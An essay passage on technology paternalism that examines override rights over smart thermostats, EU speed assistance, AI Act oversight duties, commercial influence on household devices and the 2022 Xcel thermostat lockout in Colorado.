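Spiekermann and Pallas (2006), in *Technology paternalism*, objected that the debate about ubiquitous computing was mostly about privacy and data security. They asked how people could keep control in surroundings that were supposed to be completely automated. They coined the term "technology paternalism" for machines that restrict or correct people for their supposed good, by rules that are hard to overrule. They suggested several ways of balancing the interests involved, including a general "right for the last word", under which a person who disagrees with a machine would get to decide.

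A right to the last word is a stronger protection than the one in the Off-Switch Game, where the robot defers to a human only while her choices are a good enough guide to what she wants. With this right, Nora could overrule her house because it is her bedroom, even if she were usually wrong about the heating. But the right secures only one of the five parts of an override, the machine's obedience. She can't have the last word on a decision she never heard about, or on one that took effect while she was asleep.

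The right to override is also hard to combine with some of the uses engineers have in mind. Spiekermann and Pallas note that the designers of one driver assistance system wanted drivers to be able to overrule it, but also wanted it to perform fully autonomous manoeuvres. They also cite a Saab device meant to discourage drunk driving by locking the car. The lock would be pointless if the driver could override it. It protects pedestrians and other drivers at least as much as the person at the wheel, so calling it paternalism seems only partly right.

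In 2026 Martina Kolpondinos, who has worked on Switzerland's electronic identity scheme, extended the idea to four abilities. Garden Patch's *Technology Paternalism Masks Coercion*, an online note on her article, describes them as follows:

- Override: people can reverse what the system decided.
- Contest: they can challenge the decision through a defined process.
- Inspect: they can see the reasoning behind it.
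- Exit: they can leave without losing what they have built up in the system.

Inspection would help Nora find out why the bedroom is cold. Contesting matters when she can't reverse a decision herself, for example because her landlord has capped the heating at 19 degrees. She could then ask a person to consider her reasons and perhaps change the cap for good. Exit matters when the other three fail. If she switched to another manufacturer's system, she might lose years of settings and routines, and the trouble of starting again could keep her with a product she dislikes. Garden Patch's *Kolpondinos (2026) Technology Paternalism* mentions that the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, includes provisions to make switching between services easier.

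Kolpondinos wrote mainly about digital identity, where a wrong decision can shut someone out of services they depend on. Her four abilities suit that setting better than they suit a device such as a lamp. An old heating timer isn't paternalistic just because it has no complaints procedure, though Garden Patch's note counts any system that fails even one of the tests as paternalistic. The tests seem most useful for decisions that people can't easily reverse by hand. Kolpondinos also points out that restrictions meant to protect people are hard to contest, because anyone who questions them risks looking irresponsible. This is a reason to examine safety claims carefully, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

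### Thermostats on hot afternoons

Some of the best evidence on how people override automated systems in their homes comes from demand response, in which power companies cut or shift electricity use when the grid is under strain. In one common form, direct load control, the company remotely raises the target temperature of its customers' air conditioning for a few hours. Customers can usually change it back, and the thermostat records when they do.

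The share of users who override automated thermostat changes varies widely between studies. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) found an override rate of 12.9 per cent among 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019. The average event began at about three in the afternoon and lasted three hours. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* (Craig, Vaishnav and Wildstein, 2022) examined 403 ecobee thermostats in a 2019 programme run by the utility Southern California Edison, and found that roughly 15 per cent of participants left each event early. In *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023), which also used donated ecobee data, users overrode 35 per cent of the load control.

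Both studies used ecobee data, so the brand of thermostat can't explain the gap between 15 and 35 per cent. One possible reason is that they counted different things. Craig and colleagues counted people who left the event, while the 2023 study describes an override as any adjustment to the target temperature, which could include someone who makes the room one degree cooler but stays in the event. The same behaviour can also produce different figures depending on whether a programme reports the share of participants who leave each event or the share who have ever left one. If 15 per cent of participants leave each event, and everyone is equally likely to do so each time, about 80 per cent will have left at least once after ten events.

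The events and households also differed. The 2021 study found that overriding depended particularly on how often people normally adjusted their thermostats, the outdoor temperature, the length of the event and people's experience of earlier events. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), based on about 5,000 households, found that override rates also varied by type of building and were generally highest in semi-detached houses. It also found that whether people had overridden earlier events was a good predictor of whether they would override the next one. A single programme in southern California has its own mix of these factors. The influence of duration is less certain, because Craig and colleagues found similar override rates for short and long events.

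Only 15 per cent of participants in the Californian programme left, but Craig and colleagues estimate that these overrides halved the savings in cooling. Suppose 100 households would each have saved one unit of electricity, and 15 left. If those 15 had gone back to their normal use, the other 85 would still have saved 85 units. For the total to fall to 50, each household that left would have had to use about 2.3 units more than it would have without any event.

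Craig and colleagues found that overrides mattered least in the first hour. By the last hour, cooling used more electricity than if nobody had taken part, because the house had warmed up and the air conditioner had to work harder than usual to cool it again. The households that left may also have been the ones with the most to save. However, Craig and colleagues' figure comes from a model of cooling demand, and the 2021 study found a much smaller effect, with overrides reducing the expected savings roughly in line with the override rate. Méndez and colleagues cite earlier work that put the loss at nearly half. A utility that assumed a loss of 15 per cent could therefore be badly short of power late in the afternoon.

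People also override faster when they want a bigger change. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* modelled how long people take to override a change in the target temperature, using records from 27,764 thermostats. On average, they took about 30 minutes if they moved the setting by 2°F and about 15 minutes if they moved it by 8°F. The researchers conclude that greater discomfort leads to a quicker override. But few houses warm or cool by close to 8°F in 15 minutes, so some people were probably reacting to the number on the display, or to hearing the air conditioner stop, before they felt much difference. The researchers also name distrust of automation as a reason for overriding, which would fit this explanation.

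They suggest using such models to personalise demand response. A utility could make smaller changes for people who are sensitive to heat, which would clearly benefit them. It could also learn how slowly to raise the temperature so that nobody notices. Recorded overrides would fall in both cases, but in the second the utility would have made people comfortable partly by keeping them unaware of the change.

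### Non-adherence or a change of mind

Much of this research treats overrides as a problem to solve. The 2023 study sorts people into "compliant" and "non-compliant" users so that utilities can direct their efforts towards those more likely to comply. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) makes the most careful case for this view. The researchers ran two field experiments with 1,385 volunteer households in California. They gave free smart thermostats to a randomly chosen group, left the rest with their old ones, and compared the two groups' energy use over 18 months.

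In experiments, households with smart thermostats used 0.09 per cent less electricity and 1.70 per cent more gas, and neither difference was statistically significant. Engineers had predicted savings of 1.3 per cent on electricity and 4.0 per cent on gas. The thermostats' schedules were reasonably efficient on average, but people overrode them nearly 1.7 times a day and usually chose a setting that used more energy. The researchers could reproduce the engineers' predictions when they looked only at households that chose efficient settings, but they caution that this doesn't prove cause and effect, since those households may differ in other ways.

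Overrides probably don't explain all of the missing savings either. Brandon and colleagues point out that the simplest engineering studies compare a perfectly programmed smart thermostat with an old one that holds the same temperature all day. Many people with old thermostats turn them down when they go out, so they waste less energy than these studies assume. Some of the promised savings may therefore have been impossible even without overrides.

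Brandon and colleagues compare the overrides to patients not taking their prescribed medicine, which doctors call non-adherence. The comparison is useful, but it partly weakens their case. A patient who forgets a tablet makes a mistake, while one who stops because the side effects are worse than the illness may be making a sound decision. Doctors need to know which has happened before they respond. Likewise, an override is a mistake only in relation to some goal, and the goal in the engineers' model was to save energy. If Nora turns up the heating because her mother is visiting, the house uses more gas, but she gets what she wanted.

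Some overrides are mistakes, though. Some people set a thermostat far too high because they think the room will warm up faster, and others forget to change it back. Someone who joined a scheme to save money may also regret in the morning turning up the heat when she was cold, much as Nora regrets reading until two. The researchers' data can't separate these cases, because a thermostat records the same two-degree change whether the person was confused, weak-willed or looking after a guest.

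A better test would be to give people the relevant information and see whether they still override the system. Nora's thermostat could show that an extra two degrees until morning will add about 40 cents to her bill. If she leaves the setting alone, the earlier overrides were probably mistakes by her own standards. If she still turns it up, she has decided that warmth is worth the money. She is entitled to make that decision badly, because she bears most of the consequences. Her heating also affects other people through pollution and strain on the grid, but higher prices or taxes could make her account for that while leaving her in control of the thermostat.

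### Speed limits that a driver can refuse

European law sets out in detail what a driver may override in a car. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) determines the speed limit from road signs, maps or both. Carsten's *Analysing intelligent speed adaptation benefits* distinguishes three versions: advisory, which only warns the driver; voluntary, which the driver must override to speed; and mandatory, which makes speeding impossible. The EU requires new cars to have ISA, but not the mandatory version. According to *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, by the European road safety group ETSC, drivers must be able to override every type of system and switch it off for the rest of the journey. In cars that limit the engine's power, a driver can exceed the speed limit by pressing the accelerator further down.

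The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules for intelligent speed assistance. A driver can switch off the whole system, or switch off only the warnings or speed control and keep the speed limit on display. A light stays on while the whole system is off. If only part of it is off, the car must signal this for at least ten seconds or until the driver dismisses the signal. Manufacturers may also let drivers silence a single warning. Switching the system back on must not take more steps than switching it off, but the rule doesn't limit how many steps switching it off can take. Volvo Cars' *Intelligent Speed Assist (ISA)* directs drivers of two of the company's electric models to a control on the central screen.

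All of this resets when the driver next starts the car. The Car Expert, a British motoring website, warns that ISA comes back even if the car was off for only a few seconds, although the regulation lets manufacturers wait until someone has opened the driver's door. The rules support most parts of an override well, since the driver can see the limit the car has detected, has a control within reach and gets confirmation that the system is off. But they deliberately make her repeat the override each time. If drivers could switch ISA off permanently, many would probably do so once and leave it off, just as most households in Sacramento stayed on whatever plan they were already on. With the reset, a driver can still turn ISA off on any journey, but a choice made in a moment of irritation doesn't stay in force for years.

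Drivers may switch the system off for reasons other than wanting to speed. Before the Commission adopted the rules, the European Cyclists' Federation argued in a position paper on the draft that drivers find sound warnings the most annoying type and would turn them off almost automatically. The car may also have the limit wrong. The regulation therefore uses the term "perceived speed limit" and requires a question mark next to any limit the car has assumed.

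The most detailed evidence on who overrides comes from British trials held between 2004 and 2006. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) covers 79 drivers who each had a car fitted with intelligent speed adaptation (ISA) for about six months. The system was active only for the middle four months. It cut the throttle at the speed limit and braked if the car went more than 2 per cent over. Drivers could override it by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor, and it took over again once they slowed to below the limit.

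The table shows the share of distance people drove with the system overridden. It also shows the speed they stayed at or below for 85 per cent of the distance, a measure traffic engineers use to detect speeding.

| Speed limit (mph) | Distance overridden | Speed in month before | Speed with ISA | Speed in month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.3% | 25.1 | 23.4 | 25.2 |
| 30 | 8.1% | 34.7 | 32.2 | 34.8 |
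| 40 | 7.7% | 43.4 | 41.4 | 43.5 |
| 50 | 7.0% | 52.8 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 60 | 1.3% | 56.3 | 55.7 | 56.0 |
| 70 | 16.3% | 78.0 | 73.7 | 76.9 |

The speeds recorded with ISA include stretches where drivers had overridden it, so the system reduced speeding even though anyone could refuse it. The effect disappeared almost completely in the last month, once the limits were gone. Drivers had accepted the car's limits while they were in place but hadn't learned to drive more slowly. They also overrode the system more often as they got used to it, and the increase didn't clearly level off.

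Younger drivers overrode ISA more than older ones, and men more than women. Drivers who had said they intended to speed also overrode it more than those who hadn't. Lai and colleagues conclude that the drivers who most needed ISA generally used it least. *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver* (Lai and Carsten, 2012) adds that drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was perhaps needed most. The evidence for this point is mixed. The high figure for overriding on 20 mph roads, where cars are most likely to meet pedestrians and cyclists, rests on less than 1 per cent of the distance driven. The even higher figure for 70 mph roads mostly concerns motorways, which have no pedestrians. On city streets, drivers who intended to speed overrode ISA about as often as the others, and the two groups differed only on fast roads.

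The trials probably understate how often the most dangerous drivers would override the system, because the researchers turned away volunteers with convictions for offences such as drunk driving and anyone who had been in more than two accidents in three years. The regulation should produce broader data, because it requires manufacturers to report the share of driving time or distance with ISA on, and the share with the detected limit observed or overridden. From July 2024, national authorities had to pass these figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years.

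In the trials, 54 per cent of drivers were willing to have ISA in their own car if using it was voluntary, and 56 per cent approved of making every driver use it. People may accept a limit more readily if it binds everyone else too, since a driver who keeps to 30 when others don't has cars pressing up behind her. But participants said they felt at greater risk with ISA when overtaking or in fast traffic.

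### Who may intervene under the AI Act

ISA lets the driver override it. Article 14 of the AI Act, the best-known European rule on human control of AI, instead gives the override to the people overseeing the system. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 article, summarises what these overseers should be able to do: understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its results correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or override a result, and interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

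These powers belong to people whom the "deployer" appoints. SpringLex's *Article 14 Human oversight* gives the Act's definition of a deployer, which covers any person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. For example, an employer that uses a high-risk system to assess its workers has to appoint someone who can overrule the assessment, but Article 14 doesn't let the workers overrule it themselves. They may be able to complain or use other rights, such as those in the GDPR.

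This arrangement makes sense if the main worry is that a machine will make decisions about people without anyone competent in charge. A trained overseer may spot errors that a worker cannot see. Under the Act's introductory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, systems should help overseers decide if, when and how to intervene. But an overseer works for the deployer and may not want to overrule a system the deployer has paid for. The person affected has the strongest motive to challenge a bad decision, but this article gives them no control over it.

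A resident gets even less. Nora uses her house in a personal capacity, so she isn't a deployer and has no duty to appoint anybody. Most home systems wouldn't count as high-risk anyway. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that an AI system doesn't have a safety function if it is intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience. This fits software that dims lamps or orders food. A system meant to prevent fires or gas leaks might have a safety function.

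Article 14 does not apply to anyone yet either, so a company that advertises human oversight under it is describing a voluntary measure or preparation for the rules. The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

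### When other people are at risk

The case for letting people override a system is strongest when the person who overrides it also bears the consequences. A driver who exceeds the speed limit puts pedestrians at risk, and they can't override the driver's choice. Mill defended people's freedom to make their own mistakes, but he thought society could restrict that freedom to prevent harm to others. On this view, mandatory speed limiters wouldn't be paternalistic, at least insofar as they protected people outside the car. The British trials strengthen the case for mandatory limiters, because the drivers who opted out of ISA tended to be those whose speeding it was meant to prevent. The average effect on speed could therefore hide much of the remaining danger.

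But taking away the override can also put others at risk. A car that mistakes a sign on a side road for the motorway's limit could slow to 30 mph in front of a lorry. A driver who is halfway through overtaking may need to accelerate to get out of the way. To compare the two dangers, researchers would need to know how often an override prevents a crash and how often it contributes to one. Both are probably very rare, and a trial that measured the speed of 79 drivers could not detect either. The comparison will also change as cars get better at detecting speed limits, so some good reasons for an override may no longer apply in ten years.

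Many options also lie between an unrestricted override and none. A car could require a firmer press on the pedal, limit each override to the time needed for overtaking, or allow overrides only above a certain speed. Lai and colleagues suggest incentives for keeping ISA active and measures to discourage overriding, especially in company fleets. Regulators could also allow every override but hold drivers accountable afterwards. The EU has largely ruled this out for ISA by barring the system from keeping or transmitting data on particular instances of speeding, except as needed for it to work or as other vehicle laws require. This protects drivers from being reported through their own cars, but it leaves lawmakers with fewer ways to deter reckless overrides short of preventing them.

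The argument is weaker for thermostats. One household that turns its air conditioning back on puts nobody in danger, and the grid is affected only if many do it at once. Utilities that expect 15 per cent of participants to leave, and know how much extra electricity those households will use, can enrol more people or arrange more supply. Craig and colleagues recommend that utilities account for overrides when estimating how much a programme contributes to reliability. On an ordinary hot day, overriding mostly makes electricity more expensive, which seems a poor reason to stop people from cooling a room they find unbearable.

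A real shortage is different, because a blackout would cut off everybody's air conditioning, including for people who might die without it. A utility could then reasonably suspend overrides for a short time if that would prevent the blackout, provided it exempted people endangered by heat and made sure customers knew about it beforehand, which some customers in Colorado did not. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a real shortage, and a utility that saves money whenever its customers use less power at peak times has a financial reason to declare one.

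## Systems that also serve companies and the state

Besides electricity companies, other outsiders have something to gain from how a house behaves. The shops that supply Nora's refrigerator want her to buy more, and its manufacturer wants to avoid lawsuits. Her government may want her to use less power at six in the evening. Better guesses about her wishes don't solve this problem, because software can predict exactly what she wants and still do something else.

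### How an outside interest gets in

One way in is the objective, meaning whatever the software tries to maximise. Suppose the refrigerator has to choose between two coffees that Nora values at $9 a packet. One costs $6 and leaves her $3 better off. The other costs $7, leaves her $2 better off and pays the refrigerator's manufacturer a commission of $1.50. If the software scores each coffee by Nora's gain plus w times the commission, it buys the dearer one when

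2 + 1.5w > 3

or when w is more than two thirds. She then loses $1 a packet, or $52 a year if she drinks one a week. She will probably never notice, because she likes the coffee. A more accurate profile could even make things worse for her, since a manufacturer that knows her tastes also knows how much it can take before she complains.

A company can get much the same result through defaults, for example by shipping the refrigerator with a partner's supermarket already selected. It can also send commands from outside. In its agreement for thermostat owners, Google describes how an electricity company notifies Google, whose servers then instruct the thermostat to change the temperature. A manufacturer can use updates to change the objective or the defaults after Nora has bought the product. The contract can permit all of this, as well as later changes to its own terms.

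Some of these are easier to detect than others. Nora can feel a change in temperature and look up who ordered it, but she can't see the value of w, and nothing about the coffee's taste would alert her to it.

### Objects that shop and sell

Brey thought designers could in principle make smart objects serve only their users, but he didn't expect them to. Firms were developing ambient intelligence partly as a new way to learn about customers and sell to them. He predicted that smart objects would emphasize needs that somebody could profit from and play down the rest.

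In Brey's example, a bathroom mirror tells a man called George that he looks tired. It recommends eight days in Hawaii for $900, has already checked that his employer can spare him, and gives him ten minutes to accept. George may well be tired, but a firm that pays for the mirror's advice has little reason to suggest going to bed earlier, because nobody earns a commission from that. If a travel agent made the same pitch, George would allow for the agent's interest in the sale. Brey worries that people will trust a device that has served them well, and that firms will use this trust to sell things.

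The consultancy Accenture went further with "silent commerce", in which objects buy things themselves. Its best-known example was a Barbie doll that detects which clothes it has, compares them with its wardrobe and orders more with the child's pocket money, perhaps without the owner knowing. *Social, Economic, and Ethical Implications of Ambient Intelligence and Ubiquitous Computing* (Bohn, Coroama and Rohs, 2004) reports that Accenture's website mentioned only "a doll" after lawyers for Mattel, the toy's manufacturer, intervened.

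Accenture also imagined a photocopier that orders its own paper, which is much less troubling because the amount people copy determines how much paper the machine needs. A doll doesn't need anything, so whoever writes its rules decides how many tennis outfits are enough. Nora's refrigerator is in between, because she does run out of milk, but somebody has to decide whether having no biscuits also counts as running out.

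If a refrigerator orders far too much food while working as specified, it is unclear who should pay. Bohn and colleagues expected companies to be tempted to shift the liability to customers in the small print, but doubted that this would hold up in court. They also warned that detailed profiles could let sellers charge each customer the most that person would pay. Amazon once tried individual prices for DVDs, but suspended the trial almost immediately when customers objected. A household whose refrigerator orders food unnoticed might have to compare receipts with neighbours to discover individual pricing.

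These were mostly predictions, and the products on sale in 2026 only partly confirm them. Alexa+'s suggestion of Thumbtack, an Amazon partner, for a faulty washing machine shows that the assistant's advice can include a partner's service, but not that customers end up with a worse repairer.

### Objects that enforce other people's rules

Bohn and colleagues also worried that products would no longer be completely "loyal" to their owners and would enforce the rules of insurers, manufacturers or the courts. They imagined a car that won't open its door because the driver has stopped in a no-parking zone. They argued that such a car would need a manual override for a driver who stops outside a hospital with a badly injured passenger. Brey added that a device might refuse to do what its owner wants because doing so could expose the manufacturer to a lawsuit.

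Loyalty seems too strong a standard. Hardly anyone would want a car that helped its owner block a fire station. The bigger problem with the locked door is that it replaces a penalty with a barrier. A driver who gets a parking ticket has already taken the passenger into the hospital and can explain this to a court afterwards. The locked door will open at the hospital only if a programmer anticipated that case. It also matters who made the rule, since residents can vote out a council that sets unreasonable parking restrictions but have no vote on a manufacturer's legal strategy.

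Monitoring that serves an insurer can spread without anyone being forced to accept it. Bohn and colleagues describe cars that report how their owners drive, so that careful drivers pay less for insurance. Suppose three drivers cost their insurer $300, $600 and $900 a year, and each pays the average of $600. The $300 driver accepts monitoring and pays $300. The average for the other two is now $750, so the $600 driver accepts monitoring too, and the last driver has to pay $900 to keep the reporting switched off. Each driver chose freely, but the first two drivers' choices raised the price of staying unmonitored from $600 to $900. Bohn and colleagues expected this to restrict drivers on low incomes most.

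### The Colorado lockout

On 30 August 2022, when it was over 90°F (32°C) near Denver, Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's house. The thermostat stayed at 78 or 79°F and displayed a message that it was locked because of an "energy emergency". According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, the electricity company Xcel Energy had locked 22,000 customers out of their thermostats for hours, and some people reported temperatures as high as 88°F at home.

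The customers whose thermostats Xcel locked all belonged to AC Rewards, a programme that lets the company adjust their thermostats on hot days. They had received a $100 credit for joining and got another $25 a year. A vice president of Xcel defended the lock by pointing out that the programme was voluntary. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reports that a unit at a power plant had gone offline during the heat, and that Xcel said it wasn't selling energy out of state at the time. This was the first time the company had locked the thermostats in the programme's six years.

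Some customers had agreed to more than they realised. On its programme page, which TheBlaze quoted at the time, Xcel told customers they could opt out of "control events" whenever they wanted. That promise seemed to rule out a lock, but Xcel immediately added that system emergencies might, on rare occasions, cause an event they could not override. Talarico told Denver7 he had no idea this could happen.

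Xcel Energy's Minnesota terms, which a South Dakota regulator received in 2019, were more exact. Customers could leave voluntary events but not mandatory ones. Xcel could call a mandatory event only after a level 2 alert under North American grid rules, which roughly means that a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. It would tell customers by email. But the terms set no maximum temperature or length for a mandatory event, and made no exception for people with medical needs.

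Customers also had a weaker right to leave voluntary events, because Xcel could remove those who did so too often. The South Dakota regulator asked why people should get a rebate if they could opt out. In Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019), the company replied that it would track opt-outs and might change the participation of customers who "abused" them. Customers who had received a free thermostat and left the whole programme within two years might have to pay for the device and its installation, or for its removal.

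People in Colorado had learned from past events to expect that they could override them. An evaluation by the consultancy Guidehouse, included in Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), covers 15 events that Xcel called in the summer of 2020. Each raised the temperature setting by 4°F for four or six hours, and customers could opt out of any of them. In surveys after three of the events, 20 per cent of all respondents, and 44 per cent of those who knew there had been an event, said they had opted out. These figures imply that fewer than half of respondents knew, so staying in was often not a decision. Most new members expected advance notice through an app or by email, but Xcel gave it only through the thermostat's app.

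Guidehouse advised Xcel to explain its events more openly and to "promote customer control of devices" in its marketing. In April 2022, four months before the lockout, Xcel announced that it would improve its communication about events. Past practice doesn't cancel a contract term, but each event that customers could leave made the exception harder to remember. A company that relies on such an exception should at least remind customers of it at the start of each summer.

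Whether the emergency justified the lock depends on how much electricity the lock itself saved. If each thermostat cut demand by one kilowatt, 22,000 of them would save 22 megawatts. Without the lock, Xcel would have lost about 4 of those megawatts if 20 per cent of customers had returned to normal use, or 11 if overrides had halved the savings, as Craig and colleagues estimated they did in California. On these assumptions, the lock added between 4 and 11 megawatts, while a large power plant unit produces several hundred.

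A few megawatts can still matter when a grid has no reserves left, but neither Denver7 nor 9NEWS reported how large the shortfall was or whether Xcel was close to cutting off anyone's power. The emergency justified asking everyone to use less. It is less clear whether it justified taking the override away from about 1.5 per cent of Xcel's Colorado customers, who were already helping.

Xcel has since changed what it tells people, but it may still be able to lock their thermostats. On an enrolment page that was online in 2026, it offers Coloradans the same payments and promises "complete control", including the right to opt out of any event. Google tells owners of its Nest thermostats that Xcel may call "critical" events at any time of day, but that they can stop participating by changing the temperature. Giving up the lock would be a real concession, but if Xcel has kept it for emergencies,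 new customers are getting less warning than Talarico's household did.

### Compulsory rules in Germany and California

Germany requires households to let the local grid operator reduce the power of certain devices when the grid is at risk of overloading. The requirement covers new heat pumps, private car chargers, air conditioners and home batteries that draw more than 4.2 kilowatts. It comes from Section 14a of the Energy Industry Act, together with Federal Network Agency rules that took effect in January 2024. In return, owners pay lower grid charges, and the operator can't refuse or delay a connection because the local grid is too weak.

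California regulates the manufacturers instead. A 2019 law, Senate Bill 49, allows the state's Energy Commission to set standards for appliances that can shift their electricity use to other hours. The first standard covers the controls for swimming pool equipment made since 29 September 2025.

| | Xcel's Minnesota terms (2019) | Germany, section 14a | California, pool controls |
|---|---|---|---|
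| Consent | The customer enrols | Not required for new devices above 4.2 kW | Required before an outside party controls the device |
| When it applies | Mandatory events need a level 2 grid alert | When the local grid is at risk of overloading | Every day, through a default schedule |
| Notice | Email | Operators record interventions and publish the areas affected | No separate events to announce |
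| Limit | None on temperature or length in a mandatory event | Each device keeps at least 4.2 kW | The schedule moves the pump's running hours |
| Override | None in a mandatory event | None | The owner can change the schedule |

The German rules give households less choice about taking part but more certainty about the result. A car charging at 4.2 kilowatts for two hours gains 8.4 kilowatt-hours, enough for roughly 45 kilometres. At the same power, a heat pump that produces three units of heat per unit of electricity would still deliver about 12.6 kilowatts of heat, which is plenty for most houses. Heat pumps above 11 kilowatts keep 40 per cent of their power. The operator may not limit ordinary household use, such as the lights or the cooker.

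It also limits only how much power the devices draw. Xcel chose the temperature in people's homes, whereas a German household with an energy management system, which coordinates its devices, can divide the remaining power as it likes. With two devices, the guaranteed total is 4.2 + 0.8 × 4.2, or about 7.6 kilowatts. If Nora had a heat pump and a car charger, she couldn't override the limit, but she could choose to warm the house first and charge the car after midnight.

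California's approach relies on people leaving defaults alone, as most households in Sacramento did with their pricing plan. The standard requires manufacturers to ship pool controls with a schedule that runs the pump around midday, when solar power is plentiful. This uses inertia well, because the water gets just as clean at noon as at six in the evening. A similar default for air conditioning would be more questionable, since people want cool air when they are hot.

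### Road crews and their employer

At work, the device usually belongs to the employer, whose interests it also serves. For *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces* (2007), Kinder, Ball and Busby spent two years studying a large British company that builds and maintains roads. They interviewed managers and workers, rode along in vans and sat in on meetings about new equipment. The company had good reasons to care about safety, as its crews worked with heavy machinery beside fast traffic. It also needed to win contracts, defend itself against compensation claims and prove which work it had done.

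One of its systems tracked the lorries that spread grit on icy roads. A manager told the drivers that the tracking was meant to help win contracts and that nobody would sit watching the data all day. Then the system recorded some drivers speeding, and the company used the records to discipline them. The drivers doubted the figures, because they had seen the system put vehicles in the wrong place during its trial, but gave in after the manager explained how it calculated speed. Later, the same kind of record showed that a driver involved in an accident had not been speeding, and many of the drivers came to see the system more favourably.

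Managers in the control room also told Kinder and colleagues that monitoring protected the workers. This was partly true, but the company was liable for most of the damage claims that a record might disprove. One crew had a camera on its vehicle, supposedly to monitor traffic. The crew disliked it and were convinced it was there to watch them.

Workers also used safety arguments. Road inspectors carried handheld computers, and the company planned to add a button that would record the position of each pothole by satellite. Managers argued that repair crews would find the holes faster and spend less time in traffic. An inspector objected that he would have to stand next to the hole to use the button, whereas without it he could drive past a hole on a dangerous roundabout and write down the details after parking. He also saw the button as one more attempt to control how he worked. Both safety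 arguments had some merit, though the system was accurate only to within ten metres, which might not be precise enough for a crew to know which of several potholes to fill.

Kinder and colleagues conclude that such systems control people less than managers intend, because workers find ways around them and use the language of safety for their own purposes. They also argue that technology paternalism is the wrong place to start, since the company was paternalistic before it bought the equipment. The first conclusion may no longer hold, because much of the inspectors' freedom came from poor satellite reception and a screen that was hard to read outdoors. An employer can fix both, and inspectors would then need a right to decide how to do an inspection in order to keep that freedom. The study also covers only one company, whose workers could appeal to strict safety laws. Office or warehouse employees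 might not have such a respectable reason to refuse.

### Power that may never be used

The argument for outside control is strongest when everybody benefits from it. Brattle's *Xcel Energy Colorado Demand Response Study*, which Xcel commissioned, notes that the company plans to cut its carbon emissions by 80 per cent between 2005 and 2030. As Xcel comes to rely on wind and solar power, which it can't turn up when demand rises, it will need customers who can use less at short notice. If households may opt out whenever they like, each can hope that the others will put up with the heat. A binding commitment solves this problem, and people can reasonably accept one in return for a more reliable grid.

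Some philosophers would object even if the commitment worked well. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when somebody else has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. He calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases, but only as long as the master allows it. On this view, if Xcel could lock the thermostats whenever it saw fit, AC Rewards was a problem before 30 August 2022, because customers had already depended on Xcel's restraint for six years.

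Xcel isn't much like a slave master, because people joined freely, got paid and could leave. Being able to leave reduces domination, but it protects people less when leaving is expensive or takes longer than the emergency, and hardly at all when every available device comes with the same terms. Road workers can also resign, but few would give up their wages to avoid a camera.

For Pettit, power is not domination when the people subject to it can effectively control how others use it, for instance through laws they can challenge. By this standard, Germany's compulsory scheme may involve less domination than Xcel's voluntary one. German owners must accept dimming, but the grid operator's power has a published limit, and owners can complain to a regulator or go to court. Xcel's customers volunteered, but under the Minnesota terms the company could change the rules whenever it liked.

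Someone who cares mainly about the grid could accept several limits without losing much. An independent grid authority, rather than the utility, could declare the emergency. The rules could set a maximum indoor temperature and exempt people for whom heat is dangerous. Some schemes already have similar limits. EnergyHub, which runs a programme for another Colorado utility, promises changes of at most four degrees for at most four hours. In Xcel's own home battery programme, Tesla tells owners that they can skip any event and that 40 per cent of the charge stays in reserve for them.

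A defender of non-domination would want the same limits but add that the company must not be able to remove them. A regulator would have to approve changes to the terms, and customers would need to be able to leave without charge and take complaints to somebody independent. Utilities could probably accept this, since they already need approval for many of their prices.

The two sides would still disagree about the lock. As a compromise, a utility could charge customers to override it. On the day of the lockout, Xcel could have let anyone unlock their thermostat by giving up that year's $25, and waived the charge for people with a medical need. This would have kept most of the savings if few people thought a cooler afternoon was worth $25. If many did, Xcel would have learned that it was paying too little for the right to lock them out. If the grid authority suspended even this override to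 prevent a blackout, it should have to publish its reasons afterwards.

Money is a poorer solution at work, because a driver who had to pay to switch off a tracker would mostly be buying back privacy from his own employer. Limiting what the employer may do with the records would help more. The road company could agree to use tracking data for discipline only in cases it had announced beforehand, and let drivers see their own records, which they could use to rebut a false accusation of speeding. A defender of non-domination would want workers to have a say before the equipment arrives. German law already gives employee-elected works councils a right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor behaviour or performance. A council at the road company could have accepted the tracker for proving which roads the drivers had gritted and refused its use for anything else.

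## Homes and buildings shared by several people

The people in Nora's house would still disagree even if no company or grid operator had any influence over it. Two people in the same room can listen to different music through headphones, but they have to share the air and the ceiling light. A system that serves both has to either combine their wishes into a single setting or follow one person's.

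### One temperature for three people

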